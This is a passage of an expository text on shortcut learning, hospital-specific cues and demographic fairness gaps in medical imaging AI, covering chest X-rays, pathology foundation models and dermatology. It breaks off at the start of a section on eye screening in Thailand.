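In the first year of the pandemic, many research groups built COVID-19 detectors from public images, often taking the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. This was an extreme version of the experiment with pneumonia rates. The disease rate was 100% in one source and 0% in the other, so a network could get a perfect score just by recognising the source.

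DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors on data of this kind. The detectors were very accurate on held-out images from the same sources and much less accurate on images from other hospitals. To find which cues the detectors used, the researchers mapped the pixels that most influenced each score. They also trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and looked at what it changed. Besides the lungs, the cues included text and side markers, the edges of the image and the position of the patient's body.

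They also warned that external validation misses a shortcut that works at the new hospital too, as chest tubes might. Zech and colleagues had suggested that a network might give every image from a portable X-ray machine a higher pneumonia score, because these machines are used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. This shortcut could work at many hospitals and still be of little use to doctors, who already know which patients are that ill.

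Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed machine-learning papers on detecting COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 papers from 2020, of which 62 passed their checks for relevance and quality. They concluded that none of the models in those 62 papers had potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Some developers had used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of patients without COVID-19, so a network could do well by telling children from adults.

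### Hidden stratification

A network can also fail on some groups of patients from the hospital it was trained on. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) described one cause, which they called "hidden stratification". A label such as "collapsed lung" covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and a model can do badly on one kind while its average performance stays high.

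Their best-known example confirmed the fear that a collapsed-lung detector might rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment. They took a network trained on the NIH X-rays and sorted the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without. Across their examples, they found relative performance differences of more than 20% on clinically important subsets. An emergency department would use the detector mostly on patients without drains, a subpopulation shift toward the cases where it performs worse.

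Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find such subsets. An expert can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set for them, which is reliable but slow. Someone can look for patterns in the model's errors. A program can also group the images by the features the network computes and flag the groups with poor results, though this works less well when those features do not separate the subsets. OODSelect, the search that found X-rays on which better models did worse, is a later automatic method.

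### Estimating shortcuts from shuffled images

Most developers have no data from a second hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to predict without such data how much performance a network will lose at a new hospital. One of their networks, which detected five conditions in chest X-rays, had an AUROC of 0.85 at the Boston hospital that supplied its training data and 0.73 at Stanford.

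Their method is to shuffle the pixels of each X-ray at random and train a second network on the results. Nobody could diagnose a patient from a shuffled X-ray, because the heart and lungs are gone. What remains is the number of pixels at each brightness, which depends on the machine and its settings. If the second network still beats guessing, Ong Ly and colleagues attribute its success to shortcuts and subtract it:

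estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5

For the Boston network this is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5, or about 0.73 using the unrounded figures, which matches the true result at Stanford. The table shows this pair and six of the other ten in the study.

| Type of data | Internal AUROC | AUROC on shuffled data | Estimated external AUROC | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
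| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, to predict readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

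The estimate was closer to the truth than the internal score in eight of the eleven pairs, equally close in one and further away in two. Ong Ly and colleagues say the estimate comes within 4% on average, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that figure. The average absolute error was 4.6 points for the estimate and 16.7 for the internal score.

Simply guessing 0.70 for every pair does nearly as well, with an average error of 5.6 points, though we know only in hindsight that 0.70 was a good guess. The electrocardiograms account for over a third of the method's total error. Without them, the average error is 3.3 points for the method and 6.2 for the constant guess, so the method does seem to capture real differences between datasets.

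The method's large error on electrocardiograms follows from its main assumption, that whatever survives shuffling will not carry over to another hospital. Networks trained on shuffled data generally scored about 0.5 on shuffled data from elsewhere, as the assumption requires, but on electrocardiograms they scored 0.60. One of the two diagnoses was a thickened heart muscle, which tends to produce larger voltages, and these remain after shuffling. The method can also err in the other direction, because it cannot detect a shortcut that depends only on how the pixels are arranged.

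Ong Ly and colleagues also found that pooling data from two hospitals did not remove the problem. When they added NIH X-rays to the Boston ones, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on shuffled data and fell from 0.73 to 0.69 at Stanford. They mention a COVID-19 study that used data from 20 hospitals and generalised well, so using more hospitals may help even though adding a second did not.

### Camelyon17 and foundation models for pathology

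Tissue slides also carry signs of the hospital they came from, because laboratories differ in how they slice the tissue, stain it to make the cells visible, and scan it. The Camelyon17 dataset, which Koh and colleagues included in WILDS, has 455,954 small image patches from 50 slides of lymph nodes at five Dutch hospitals. A network is trained on patches from three of the hospitals to detect whether the centre of a patch contains tumour, then tested on patches from the other two.

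*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a new run of the standard WILDS training method. The resulting model was 96.6% accurate on held-out patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate on patches from the two new hospitals. About half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

That network learned from the Camelyon17 patches alone. Developers now usually start from a pathology foundation model, which has been trained on a vast number of unlabelled tissue images and turns each patch into a list of features. They then train a small classifier on those features. *PRISM* (2026) trained classifiers this way at one Camelyon17 hospital and tested them at another, for all twenty ordered pairs. The average AUROC was 0.849 with CLIP, which was trained on general internet pictures, and between 0.966 and 0.995 with seven pathology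 models, the best being Virchow2.

On this task, foundation models have nearly solved the problem of generalising to a new hospital. The test shows that their features still work after a change of stain and scanner. It cannot show whether a classifier would learn the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, because all the training patches come from one hospital, so the hospital cannot predict the label. A developer who gets most cancer cases from one hospital and most healthy tissue from another also needs to know whether the features reveal the hospital.

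The features that pathology foundation models extract from tissue slides can reveal which hospital the slides came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten models on patches of five types of cancer from five medical centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the type of cancer with only 83%. The researchers also classified each patch by the labels of the patches with the most similar features. When this gave the wrong answer, they checked where the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of them would have come from the same centre as the patch being classified. For the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2, the share was over 95%.

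Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended this work to 20 models and 34 medical centres in a benchmark called PathoROB. Its main measure is the robustness index:

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

For each patch, the program finds the patches with the most similar features. SO is the number of these that show the same class of tissue but come from another centre, and OS is the number that show a different class but come from the same centre. The index is 1 if all the counted patches match the original only in tissue class, and 0 if they all match it only in centre. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877, and those with more training data tended to score higher.

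BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, describes a classifier that learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and then confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

An average score can also hide such failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured robustness image by image. It found that for every tissue-patch model it examined, including those that did well on average, technical differences outweighed biology on some images.

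### Different scans of the same patient

Even if the features identify the hospital, a classifier may not rely on that information. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, tested this with eight foundation models. They trained networks on the models' features to predict survival in patients with bowel cancer, then applied them to 2,875 other patients. Each had one slide from a British laboratory and a second, from the same tumour, that a Norwegian laboratory had stained and then scanned on five machines.

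A patient's predicted outlook often depended on which scan was used. With six of the foundation models, two scans of the same patient led to the same classification 90 to 93% of the time, compared with about 86% for Phikon-v2 and 80% for Hibou-L. Some of the disagreement may come from real differences between the two pieces of tissue, and patients close to the threshold are easily reclassified.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reported more encouraging results. Several of the seven models it tested on soft-tissue tumours performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining.

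### What correction achieves

The easiest corrections do not change the foundation model. Stain normalisation adjusts the colours of every slide to a common standard, and batch correction removes average differences between hospitals from the model's features. Kömen and colleagues found that such methods reduce the risk of hospital-driven errors but do not eliminate it.

Henriksen and colleagues instead added two penalties to the final classifier's training loss, one for computing different features from two scans of the same tissue and one for giving the two scans different final scores. Agreement between scans rose above 95% for six of the eight foundation models. In a second task, predicting whether bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, the AUROC with Virchow2 rose from 0.64 to 0.73. When the penalties were too heavy, the predictions became more consistent but less accurate. The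 method also needs training slides scanned on at least two machines.

Two groups retrained the foundation models themselves. One group, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), raised the average robustness index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's features for the Camelyon slides fell into clusters that matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained tumour. Afterwards the clusters largely matched tumour and normal tissue, even though the retraining had used no slides from those hospitals. The researchers work at the company Waiv, which released two of the improved models but not the method.

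*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) gives a full recipe, called SPECTRA. It uses a public set of slides with 46 types of human tissue, which a laboratory stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. The training task is to take a patch from one scan and find the same spot among 900 patches from another scan. In simplified form, the loss for each patch is

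−ln( e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all 900 candidates )

Here s is the similarity between the features of the patch and those of its true match, sⱼ is its similarity to candidate j, and τ is a constant, 0.07. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so the network cannot find the match by recognising either and has to use the tissue.

SPECTRA raised the robustness index of all seven models in the study, by between 0.05 and 0.37. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. The models also improved on average at predicting gene activity and at classifying whole slides, two tests the researchers did not use to make that decision. But calibration got worse for four of the seven models. On one set of cancer images, accuracy scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. The models may have lost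 either a shortcut that used to help them on those images or real information about the tissue, and the experiments don't show which. Neither group tested whether its retrained models lead to more accurate diagnoses.

### Searching a dataset for cues before training

A developer can also look for possible shortcuts before training a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool for this, G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced Bias Testing). An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it has utility, meaning that it helps to predict the label, and is detectable, meaning that a program can infer it from the image or text. In the pneumonia study, the hospital had high utility, with an AUROC of 0.861 on its own, and was detectable in more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

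The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) reports that, in a collection of images, the tool found the highest risk in the height and width of the image and the year of collection. In a set of health records for studying stigmatising language by doctors, the medical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks.

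This kind of audit can rank only attributes that someone has recorded or measured. It would have flagged the hospital in the pneumonia data, but it would have flagged the reversed images from Mount Sinai's emergency department only if the records listed the department or type of machine. A high rank shows only that a network could use the attribute. To find out whether a particular network does, a developer has to test that network on patients for whom the attribute no longer predicts the disease.

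## Chest X-rays by race, sex and age: fairness that does not carry over to new hospitals

A network can learn to identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, as well as the hospital that took the image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which most radiologists assume nobody can see in an X-ray. The networks distinguished Asian, Black and white patients with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out images from the training hospitals and 0.91 to 0.98 on images from other hospitals.

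This was worrying because an earlier paper, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), had found that disease classifiers missed illness more often in several under-served groups, including Black patients and women. A network that can recognise a patient's race or sex may be using them as shortcuts to a diagnosis. Removing that information from the network might make it fairer, but researchers disagree about whether networks use these shortcuts, and a model made fair this way in one hospital may not be fair in another.

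### What reveals a patient's race

Gichoya's team looked for the cue by giving models only part of the information, or by damaging the images.

| What the model received | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.54–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Blurred X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| X-rays without their brightest areas, such as bone | 0.96 (Black patients) |

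None of these tests isolated a cue. With only a ninth of the image, networks usually did almost as well as with the whole. They also did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A local marker like the metal token in the pneumonia study is an unlikely explanation, because two of the hospitals X-rayed all their patients in the same places and in the same way.

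*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but they predicted race less accurately, and that ability did not carry over well to other institutions. They seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ on average between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such characteristics could explain part of their own result.

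### Missed disease in under-served groups

Seyyed-Kalantari's team trained networks on three public collections totaling 707,626 chest X-rays. They studied the label "no finding", meaning the image shows none of the listed diseases. A false positive occurs when the model gives this label to an ill patient. If a hospital used the model to decide whom doctors see first, that patient would go to the back of the queue.

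In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the model more often labelled ill patients healthy if they were women, under 20, Black, Hispanic or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. This error was often more common still among patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The opposite error, labelling a healthy patient ill, was generally less common in the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was biased towards labelling these patients healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them.

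The pattern was similar in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, but not in the NIH images, where the model most often missed disease in men and in patients over 80, though the test set had very few people that old. The NIH hospital's patients are unusual because it admits only people with illnesses that its institutes are studying.

### Two objections to the underdiagnosis result

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the groups differ in ways that would produce unequal error rates even without bias in the model. In the Stanford images, 7 to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14 to 21% of women under 40. A model that has learned this difference gives younger women higher "no finding" scores. With the same threshold for everyone, it then correctly clears more of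 the healthy young women and wrongly clears more of the ill ones. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had taken this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis. The explanation does not rule out a demographic shortcut, since the model may have to recognise that a patient is young to give those scores.

Their second objection concerns the labels, which a program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Suppose doctors overlook disease in one group, so that 20 of every 100 patients labelled "no finding" in that group are actually ill. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes would agree with the labels and look fair, while a model that correctly detects disease in those 20 patients would appear to make 20 errors in that group and look less fair. Because the training and test labels came from the same reports, the test results don't show whether a model is accurate or is repeating the doctors' mistakes.

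Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had already argued, correctly, that a patient wrongly sent home because of a model's error suffers the same harm whatever caused the error, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by resampling the data or adjusting thresholds. If the labels are wrong for one group, doctors probably need to relabel the images.

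Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the first objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease rates, and evaluated the same models again. The table shows the share of ill patients the model labelled healthy and the share of patients with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) whose effusion it missed.

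| Error and hospital | Black patients, original test | White patients, original test | Black patients, redrawn test | White patients, redrawn test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill but declared healthy, Stanford | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill but declared healthy, Boston | 25% | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Missed effusion, Stanford | 29% | 23% | 28% | 22% |
| Missed effusion, Boston | 21% | 16% | 20% | 15% |

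The first gap disappeared at Stanford and nearly disappeared in Boston, so differences between the groups of patients explain most of it. The gap for effusions hardly changed. In Boston, the model also gave fewer false alarms for Black patients and had about the same AUROC for both groups, so its threshold was in effect stricter for Black patients. At Stanford, it was slightly worse at detecting effusions in Black patients at any threshold, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.87.

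### Encoding is not use

Researchers often use a probe to check whether a disease model has learned about race. They keep the network's features and retrain only its final layer to predict race. Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful probe does not prove that the model uses race in diagnosis. On the Stanford images, probing a disease model gave an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80 for race, while probing a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79. The ImageNet network had not trained on any X-rays, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis.

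A network's features can contain information about race without affecting its disease score, because the score depends on how the final layer combines them. Suppose that a network computes two features, a and b, that the disease score is a + b, and that race shows up in a − b. Raising a by one and lowering b by one changes a probe's prediction of race but leaves the disease score unchanged. When Glocker's team examined the features of their own models, they found no strong evidence that the models used race, though they found some association between race and the scores for effusion.

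A network is more likely to use an attribute if doing so lowers its training loss. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* by training networks to detect narrowed leg arteries from photoacoustic images of the calf. A scanner makes these images by sending light into the body and recording the sound that the tissue produces. Every training set had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of ill and healthy people, but the researchers varied how many of the ill people were men.

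When all the ill people in the training data were men, the AUROC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test than on a test with the same imbalance. Networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on every test. This is fairly direct evidence that the networks used sex as a shortcut, although the study had only 147 participants and the confidence intervals are wide.

### Fairness gaps in 3,456 models

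Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a much larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, using six collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford, Alicante, Hanoi and two sources in Bethesda, Maryland.

1. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images. This number comes from four labels (no finding, effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four demographic attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random seeds.
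2. They measured each model's fairness gap on held-out Boston patients. For "no finding" this was the difference between two groups' false positive rates, and for the three diseases it was the difference in false negative rates. Both count ill patients whom the model misses.
3. They probed each model's features for the demographic attribute and recorded the AUROC.
4. They ran the same models on X-rays from the other five collections, with no further training.

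With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 was as large as 30 percentage points. Age gaps also appeared in a collection of eye photographs, where the false negative rate for retinal disease differed by 43 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 60–80, but by only 3 points between the sexes. In a collection of skin photographs, all the gaps were below 2 points.

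Models whose features contained more demographic information also had larger fairness gaps. For "no finding", the correlation between the probe's AUROC and the gap was 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. For collapsed lungs and sex, it was 0.59. These correlations suggest that the models used the information, since there is otherwise no obvious reason for the gap to grow with it, although Yang and colleagues agree that a model can encode an attribute without using it.

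Such a correlation could still have another cause, such as a setting that affects both the features and the gap. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a related test, in which developers compare versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees and check whether fairness changes too. To check the explanation that Glocker's team had found for much of the racial gap, Yang's team also balanced the test set by age, race and disease rate. Some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

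### Removing demographic information

One way to remove an attribute from a network's features is adversarial training. The network has the usual feature extractor and a final layer that predicts disease. Developers add a second predictor, the adversary, which tries to infer the patient's group from the same features. The two parts train against each other:

- the adversary minimises L_group
- the rest of the network minimises L_disease − λ × L_group

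L_disease is the loss for predicting disease, L_group is the adversary's loss for predicting the group, and λ sets the weight given to removing group information. Because of the minus sign, the feature extractor's loss falls as the adversary's loss rises. If training succeeds, the adversary predicts the group no better than chance.

Removing all information about a group can also remove information about disease. Suppose that half the patients are old, and that 30% of old patients and 10% of young ones have an enlarged heart. Three out of four patients with an enlarged heart are then old, so even a feature that showed only the heart's condition would help the adversary guess a patient's age. Reducing the adversary's accuracy to chance would therefore make the diagnosis worse. A variant called conditional adversarial training avoids this by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis,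 among whom the feature provides no further clue about age.

Gichoya's team had suspected that removing information about race might be impossible, since race remained detectable after every reasonable change they made to the images. Adversarial training changes the model's features rather than the images, and it can be useful even if traces of an attribute remain. In the Boston data, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Adversarial training and group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, both closed this gap with a similar overall AUROC.

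But these models got worse in other ways. For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps between age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration between those groups (a correlation of −0.85). When calibration differs, the same risk score corresponds to a different actual risk for a young patient than for an old one. Fairer models also had lower precision, meaning a smaller share of their positive results were right.

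### Fair in one hospital and unfair in another

When Yang's team tested the models on data from other hospitals, a model with a higher AUROC in Boston usually had a higher one elsewhere, much as accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on new photographs. Fairness was far less predictable. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs with sex and race combined, which means that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5, so in half of them a small gap in Boston gave other hospitals little assurance that the model would be fair there.

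A gap can appear at a new hospital even if there was none before, because the change in the data may affect one group more than another. Yang and colleagues split the new gap into three parts:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + change for group 1 − change for group 2

For example, they trained a model on the Stanford images to predict "no finding" and tested it in Boston. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. (These figures imply an original gap of +0.1, but the paper gives −0.1, probably because of a small sign or rounding error.) If both rates had risen by 3.9 points, the model would still have looked fair, even though it would have missed more ill patients of both sexes.

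According to Schrouff and colleagues, whose skin classifier had lost its fairness in Colombia, gaps in error rates stay the same in a new place if the model's inputs have the same distribution there for patients of the same group and diagnosis. Even two departments of one hospital may not meet this condition. In a second experiment, they trained a model to predict from health records which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients from general units and tested it on 10,442 from heart units in the same hospital.

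The gap in accuracy between the sexes grew from 1% to 2.7%. The largest gap between age groups was about 7% in both places, but the groups at a disadvantage changed. Patients aged 45–64 went from being among the worse-served groups in the general units to being among the better-served in the heart units.

### Which model to choose

A developer without data from the new hospital has to choose a model by its results at the original one. Yang's team compared eight rules for making this choice. They first discarded models whose overall AUROC was too far below that of the best ordinary model. They then used each rule to choose a model from the Boston results, and measured how much its fairness gap at the new hospital exceeded that of the fairest model there. They averaged the results over 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute.

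Choosing the model whose features revealed the least about the patient's group worked better at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. Among training methods, adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap at new hospitals. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, greatly overstate the strength of the evidence because they come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 combinations. The result is also an average, so a hospital cannot assume that this way of choosing a model will work for the disease and patients it cares about.

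*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why results differ between the original hospital and new ones. If the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, removing demographic information cannot improve performance, because anything that helped to predict the label in training still helps. Under a distribution shift, removing it may improve performance if the information was a shortcut that no longer predicts the label. Whether it does should depend on how the bias entered the training data and how much the images reveal about a patient's demographic group.

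At the time of Yang's study, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. These results are a good reason to test fairness again at each hospital and to keep measuring it after the hospital starts using the model.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The fairer models lost calibration partly because of the training methods, but also because some measures of fairness cannot all be equal across groups when a disease is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a group has n patients, of whom a share p are ill. Let TPR be the true positive rate, or sensitivity, and let PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are right.

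1. The number of true positives is TPR × p × n.
2. If a share PPV of the positive results are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the number of healthy patients, (1 − p) × n, gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Now let two groups have the same TPR of 0.8 and the same PPV of 0.6, but different rates of disease.

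| | Group where 30% are ill | Group where 10% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients out of 1,000 | 300 | 100 |
| Ill patients with a positive result | 240 | 80 |
| Healthy patients with a positive result | 160 | 53 |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700, or 23% | 53 of 900, or 6% |

The model detects the same share of ill patients in both groups (equal TPR), and a positive result is equally reliable in both (equal PPV). But a healthy person in the first group is almost four times as likely to get a false positive. Equalising the false positive rates would make either the TPR or the PPV unequal, unless the disease were equally common in both groups or the model made no false positives. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, arises from the same arithmetic.

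The results from Seyyed-Kalantari's team show this conflict. The model missed illness more often in young patients than in older ones, which was unfair to the young. But its negative results favoured them, because a young patient labelled healthy was more likely than an older one to be healthy. This was because fewer young patients were ill to begin with. The rate of missed illness seems more important for a tool used to decide who sees a doctor first, because a missed illness delays treatment. A doctor deciding how far to trust a negative result needs to know how often such results are right.

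### Levelling down

A model's error rates can also become equal through levelling down, which means that the model gets worse for the group it used to serve best. Suppose that it misses 10% of ill men and 20% of ill women. If it ignored one in nine of its correct positive results for men, it would miss 20% of ill men too. The fairness gap would be zero, but more ill men would go untreated and no woman would be better off. Yang's team warn that enforcing equal error rates often worsens overall performance in this way.

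Setting a separate threshold for each group can lead to the same outcome. Each threshold gives a pair of true and false positive rates, and a group's ROC curve plots all of its pairs. Two groups can have the same pair of rates only where their curves meet. If one group's curve lies entirely above the other's, the developer can equalise both rates only by adding random errors for the better-served group. Equalising only one rate is easier, but it may widen the gap in the other.

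Separate thresholds are also hard to use in practice. The hospital has to know each patient's group, and self-reported race can change with a person's age or circumstances. Combining the two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance in the Boston study would require 180 thresholds, many for groups too small to set one reliably.

One safeguard is to report a model's performance for its worst-served group along with the gap. In the example above, the worst rate of missed disease stays at 20% after the change, so the change would not count as an improvement. By this test, levelling down doesn't explain the success of the repairs in Boston, because Yang and colleagues found that the fairness gaps could shrink without much loss of AUROC for the worst-served group.

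### When sex or age is medically relevant

Treating every demographic attribute as a shortcut can also harm patients. Sex affects breast cancer risk, so a model that ignored it would assess that risk less accurately. Yang's team suggest that in such cases the model should rely on the attribute only as much as its true causal effect justifies. This goal is sensible but hard to meet, because the size of that effect is often unknown.

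Age is the hardest case in the X-ray studies. Older patients have more disease, and Glocker's team found that young patients' X-rays clustered with the "no finding" label in their model's features, as one would expect of an accurate model. The same association may lead the model to miss disease in a young person who is ill. Removing age information from the features might therefore help that patient but lower accuracy for others. The large age gaps in Boston could come partly from a shortcut and partly from real differences in how disease looks in young and old bodies, and a fairness gap alone does not show how much each contributes.

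Race is different because much of its effect on disease is likely to be indirect, for example through income, and can vary between places and over time. A model that used race to predict disease might therefore be right on average in Boston but wrong in Hanoi, even if the association in Boston were real. Yang's team would let those who deploy the model decide whether it should use such attributes.

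### Skin tones that training data lack

Women made up 48% of the images in the Boston collection, yet the model missed illness more often in women than in men, so a shortage of images cannot easily explain the gap. A shortage is a more plausible explanation in dermatology, because many collections contain few pictures of dark skin.

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images, a test set of 656 photographs of skin conditions from patients with light, medium and dark skin, with every diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. Three existing AI models were tested on telling malignant conditions from benign ones. Their AUROCs were 27 to 36% lower than in their original tests, and they did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Uncommon diseases also contributed to the drop.

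Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin, and many collections take their labels from dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye. A model trained on more pictures of dark skin with such labels could learn the same mistakes, as Bernhardt's team feared for X-rays. Labels from biopsies avoid much of this problem, although biopsied lesions are not representative of all lesions.

Continuing to train the models on some of the new photographs, known as fine-tuning, closed the gap in performance between light and dark skin. Encouragingly, a few hundred varied and well-labelled images were enough. But the photographs for fine-tuning and testing came from the same collection, so the result does not show that the models would be equally fair at another clinic.

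### Foundation models and newer repairs

Foundation models have made tumour detection much more reliable across hospitals, but they have not removed demographic gaps in reading chest X-rays. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested a model trained on X-rays and text. On the Boston images, its false positive rate for "no finding" differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18–40. This gap is similar to the larger age gaps Yang's team found in conventional networks, and differences in disease rates may again explain part of it.

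A foundation model may also encode demographic information more strongly. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* used images from 42,884 patients to compare one with a network trained on the Stanford X-rays. The foundation model's features differed more between men and women and between racial groups. Given what Glocker's team found about probes, these larger differences are a reason to test such a model for unfairness but not proof that it is unfair.

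Most repairs require a record of each training patient's group, which hospitals often lack. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed CAPRA, a method that estimates attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray from the image itself. This is possible because medical images reveal so much about the patient. CAPRA corrects its estimates using a small set of patients with complete records, then passes the corrected estimates to an existing repair.

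When the task was to detect effusions on the Stanford X-rays, adding CAPRA to group distributionally robust optimisation raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 48.1% to 61.4%. For Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images that a first network gets wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.9%. Two other methods gained about two points each. But last-layer retraining alone had the highest accuracy of all, 77.7%, and adding CAPRA lowered it to 74.5%. CAPRA did more for photographs of the retina, where it improved all five methods.

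*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a network, mainly for outlining organs and tumours, that contains several small networks called experts. A separate router for each group of patients selects which experts process an image. When the groups were hospitals, this reduced the gap in accuracy between them by up to 30.7% compared with the most accurate earlier method. All the test patients came from hospitals that had supplied training data. A patient from any other hospital would have no router, so developers would have to train one or reuse one from a hospital whose patients and scanners may differ.

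## Screening in working clinics: eye disease in Thailand and breast cancer in Sweden

Most studies of chest X-rays and tissue slides run networks on stored images that already have diagnoses. In a working clinic, a nurse has to take the picture, the software has to accept it, and the patient has to act on the result. Google's eye-screening system had problems at these steps in Thailand, even though its diagnoses were accurate. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening went better, partly because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

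### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early, and it shows up in photographs of the retina. When Google brought its screening system to Thailand, the country had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the answer could take ten weeks. Google's network was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle answer within ten minutes.

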